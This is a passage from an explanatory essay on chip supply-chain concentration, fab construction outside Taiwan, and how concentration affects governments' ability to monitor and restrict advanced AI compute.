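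The higher cost of American production is a minor obstacle for AI companies. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5 to 20 per cent more than chips from Taiwan. If a wafer costs $20,000 and contains 40 working accelerator dies, a 20 per cent premium adds $100 to each die, or 0.4 per cent of the price of a $25,000 H100. The lack of construction workers, experienced engineers and time is a much bigger obstacle.

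### More factories, more places to watch

Chip designers and their customers want several sources for every part, both to protect them from accidents and embargoes and to give them bargaining power. Barnett, by contrast, calls the concentration of the supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve, because it leaves inspectors fewer places to watch. Barnett would use export controls to stop more countries from acquiring chipmaking capacity, or at least to limit sales of chipmaking machines to places likely to accept inspection later.

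The same concentration creates the danger in Taiwan, where a disaster would harm monitoring as well as supply. Governments would rush to build fabs wherever they could, putting security of supply first. Barnett also warns that a war between the United States and China would rule out even basic talks on restraining AI.

Spreading production among allies meets much of Barnett's minimum condition. Most of the added fabs belong to TSMC, whose records cover all its sites. Even if the number of advanced fabs doubled, inspecting them would be much easier than inspecting the thousands of places where chips end up.

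Suppose Taiwan makes 90 per cent of accelerator dies and the United States makes 10 per cent. Losing Taiwan's output leaves the world with a tenth of its supply. If the shares become 60 per cent for Taiwan, 30 for the United States and 10 for Japan, losing Taiwan's output leaves 40 per cent, provided that packaging and memory production have spread too. The index of concentration by country falls from 8,200 to 4,600, but a buyer whom all three governments want to exclude is no better off.

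The arrangement works best if governments spread fabs across more places but leave production of the machines concentrated. Fabs can keep running for years after ASML stops delivering machines, so relying on one machine supplier is much less dangerous than relying on fabs on one island. ASML's orders would also still show where anyone was building a new fab. A long stoppage at ASML or Zeiss would still hold back growth in chipmaking capacity everywhere, and existing fabs would need another source of spare parts.

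The ability to deny access is harder to preserve than the ability to monitor. Every additional country that hosts fabs has a say over exports and an industry to protect, and the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act shows how an ally may use that influence. Fabs also last for decades, longer than many governments' foreign policies. The United States could apply its law to most of the new fabs because of the tools inside them, but it would have to be willing to do so against allies.

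Moving production to the United States may make inspection harder. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspectors and depends on foreign support, whereas the United States could refuse to admit inspectors to fabs in Arizona. A treaty that opened every allied fab to inspectors would still leave out Chinese fabs, which China is least likely to open if it built them to escape foreign control. Once those fabs can run on Chinese EUV machines, inspectors will no longer be able to locate all the world's leading-edge capacity from ASML's orders.
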